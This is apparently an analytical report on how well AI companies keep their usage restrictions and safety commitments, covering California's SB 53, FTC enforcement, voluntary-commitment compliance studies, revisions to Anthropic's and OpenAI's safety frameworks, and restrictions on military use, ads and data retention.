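Anthropic's 2025 decision to train on consumers' chats mostly avoids the problem in the Gateway case, because the company told users in advance and applied the change only to new and resumed chats. Resumed chats are the weak point, because reopening an old conversation apparently makes all of it available for training. The Gateway order required "express affirmative" consent for old data. It binds only Gateway, and it is debatable whether a user gives such consent by clicking "Accept" above a switch that is already on.

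California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving, for example, a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

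A developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the framework is illegal, but a company that expects to miss a commitment can legally amend it first and explain why. The law doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper (2025) points out, so the company is the first to judge whether an edit needs explaining. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in mid-2025. The publicity from a lawsuit would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

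Neither law reaches many of the restrictions that companies have reversed.

| Restriction | FTC Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on chats, retention, ads | Covers broken promises and new uses of old data | Doesn't apply |
| Military limits | At most, covers false claims to consumers | Excludes lawful federal activity and yields to conflicting federal contracts |
| Sexual content and campaigning | Covers false claims about the product | Requires developers to list general restrictions when they release a new model |
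| Safety frameworks | Covers false claims to consumers | Requires publication, compliance and reasons for material changes |

The duty to list restrictions is the only part of SB 53 that directly concerns usage policies. It covers "generally applicable" restrictions, so a developer could list its ban on weapons work without mentioning an exception for one government customer. The law doesn't require the developer to keep the ban.

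### Whether companies keep promises about their own conduct

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that voluntary commitments by AI developers are in practice the main form of governance for the most capable systems. They also have the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements the paper compares, which include the EU's AI Act and American regulation of medical devices. Companies may therefore be no better at keeping promises about their own conduct than promises about their customers' conduct, even though they have far more control over their own.

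The fullest check on such promises covers eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangerous behavior. They gave each of the 16 companies that signed a point for every question on which documents the company had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

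The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17 percent there, and 11 scored zero.

A company may have kept its word and still scored zero. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defenses against theft. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so they had few weights to protect. The scores measure what the public can confirm, which is less than what the companies did. The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed anything, since a company could score points for work it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had set up a way to monitor whether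 the companies followed through.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies pledged to adopt policies for evaluating severe risks from their most advanced models by February 10, 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked whether each had publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge and found that ten had not, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F, but it didn't explain its grading method in the announcement, so the count of ten is more informative. Most of the companies fell short even though outsiders can easily check a published policy.

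A company that adopts a framework can still rewrite it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both revised theirs to take account of what rivals do.

| Framework | Earlier commitment | Revised commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | 2023: the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety procedures fall behind. 2024: no training or deployment without "adequate safeguards" | February 2026: recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
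| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: deploy only models whose risk, after safeguards, is "medium" or lower | April 2025: deploy highly capable models only with sufficient safeguards, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |

The 2023 wording comes from PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Under the 2026 version, Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models are containing catastrophic risk. Neither promise applies if even one serious competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation and the one in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. An April 2026 clarification says that Anthropic can still pause whenever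 it thinks it should, as it always could.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the rewrite. Its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the protections it had planned for future models might be impossible for a single company to achieve. It also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

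The argument about careless rivals is serious, but Anthropic knew most of it when it made the promise. By its own account, it expected from the start that the later safeguards would be hard to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would have stepped in by then. It also wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses while others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the commitment before having to face the consequences of keeping it.

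Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult". The timing suggests that the old policy may have been close to being tested. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic replies that it always called the policy a "living document". Both can be true, and a promise that a company can revise at any time deserves less trust than the original wording suggested.

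The older policy affected what Anthropic built. The company says it developed better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons to comply, and it activated these stricter protections in May 2025. That same month, it narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer had to protect models against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the dangers at that level mostly did not involve employees stealing a model. This is plausible, but a company about to fall under a standard is badly placed to judge whether the standard is too strict.

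OpenAI's clause about rivals has more conditions. The company said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions would make an adjustment visible, though OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them. The April 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, and OpenAI now handles it partly through its ban on political campaigning. Moving a risk from the framework to the usage policy weakens the protection, because SB 53 requires OpenAI to give reasons for changing the framework but not for changing the usage policy.

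Companies' promises about their own conduct have therefore not held up clearly better than their rules for customers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the fifth in under five months, counting the rewrite. The company called the first update after the rewrite minor, but a later one revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for laws such as SB 53, so California may not be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

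GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the early frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. These laws are more durable than the frameworks themselves. Anthropic could withdraw its own promise to pause, but it has no such power over California's requirement to publish a framework and follow it.

The rewrite took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use. Anthropic loosened its well-known promise to pause that day, and two days later it publicly refused to give up its limits on military use. No public evidence connects the two decisions. One difference is that the military limits were narrow and a specific customer was demanding their removal, so giving them up would have looked like surrender, while the promise to pause depended on technical judgments that few outsiders could follow.

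### Five restrictions to watch

The same questions about cost, visibility and control apply to restrictions that are in force now.

| Restriction | What protects it | What presses on it | Early sign of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's two military limits | A public refusal and sworn statements in court | The supply chain risk designation and lost business | A settlement, or new terms that apply only "where the law requires" |
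| OpenAI's limits in its Pentagon agreement | The contract, and filters that OpenAI says it controls | A customer that wants fewer refusals | Models running on military devices, or a new agreement with the NSA |
| OpenAI's hold on erotica | Lawsuits and unreliable age prediction | User demand and the need for growth | Identity checks for adults, or published research on emotional attachment |
| Anthropic's promise of no ads in Claude | Marketing built on the promise, and income from businesses | The cost of free users, and rivals' advertising revenue | A cheaper plan, or a new advertising clause in the privacy policy |
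| Anthropic's 30-day retention for users who refuse training | The FTC, privacy law and the small number who refuse | Safety monitoring and court orders | A broader definition of flagged chats |

Anthropic's military limits have survived the most expensive test of any restriction here. They depend almost entirely on the company's willingness to bear the cost, though giving in would also be embarrassing after such a public refusal. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling makes holding out more expensive, and a successful rehearing would make it less so. The limits are more likely to narrow than to disappear, and the weapons limit is more likely to give way than the surveillance limit. If the two sides settle, it will therefore be most useful to compare the terms with the weapons clause in OpenAI's contract.

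OpenAI will probably keep to the wording of its Pentagon agreement, because it adds little to what existing rules already require. OpenAI also says that it runs the models itself and controls the filters. This protection matters more, but outsiders can't check it. It would weaken if OpenAI agreed to put a model on a drone or another military device, even if the agreement's wording stayed the same. Another early sign of weakening would be a further loosening of OpenAI's public principles, like the one in July 2026.

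The hold on erotica is the weakest commitment of the five, because OpenAI never promised to keep it. The obstacles to lifting it are the research OpenAI says it wants, unreliable age checks, and lawsuits over users who became attached to ChatGPT. Asking adults for identification would largely solve the age problem. Lifting the hold in the next year would be less surprising than lifting any of the other restrictions, and it might also do the least harm if the age checks worked.

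In February 2026, days before OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, Anthropic promised that Claude would remain free of ads, that advertisers would not influence its answers, and that those answers would not include product placements users had not asked for. It promoted the decision with a Super Bowl commercial that mocked ads in chatbots. Anthropic argued that people tell an assistant personal things, and that advertising would give the company a reason to prolong conversations rather than make them useful. It also left open the possibility of changing the policy, saying that if it ever had to revisit the decision, it would be open about its reasons.

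Anthropic's promise to keep Claude free of ads is firmer than Altman's 2024 remark that ads were a "last resort", a position OpenAI abandoned within two years. Anthropic has made the absence of ads a selling point, so a reversal would be visible and humiliating. It also earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers and needs advertising less than OpenAI does. The FTC could act if Anthropic called Claude ad-free while showing ads, but not simply because it announced a new policy. The promise seems fairly safe while business revenue keeps growing. A downturn would make it harder to keep, and the easiest first step would be to show ads only to free users.

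The 30-day retention period has the best legal protection because it is a specific promise about personal data. An FTC official said in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) that "[t]he FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make". Keeping this promise also means losing little training data, since few people seem to opt out of training.

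Safety work puts more pressure on Anthropic's 30-day retention limit for consumers than advertising or training does. By April 2026, Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. About ten weeks later, it began requiring business customers to let it keep data from its most powerful models for 30 days. Since 30 days was enough for that purpose, Anthropic has little obvious reason to lengthen the period for consumers yet. But the limit already doesn't cover chats that its systems flag as violating its usage policy. If Anthropic widened the definition of a flagged chat, it could keep many more conversations past 30 days without changing the figure in its privacy policy.
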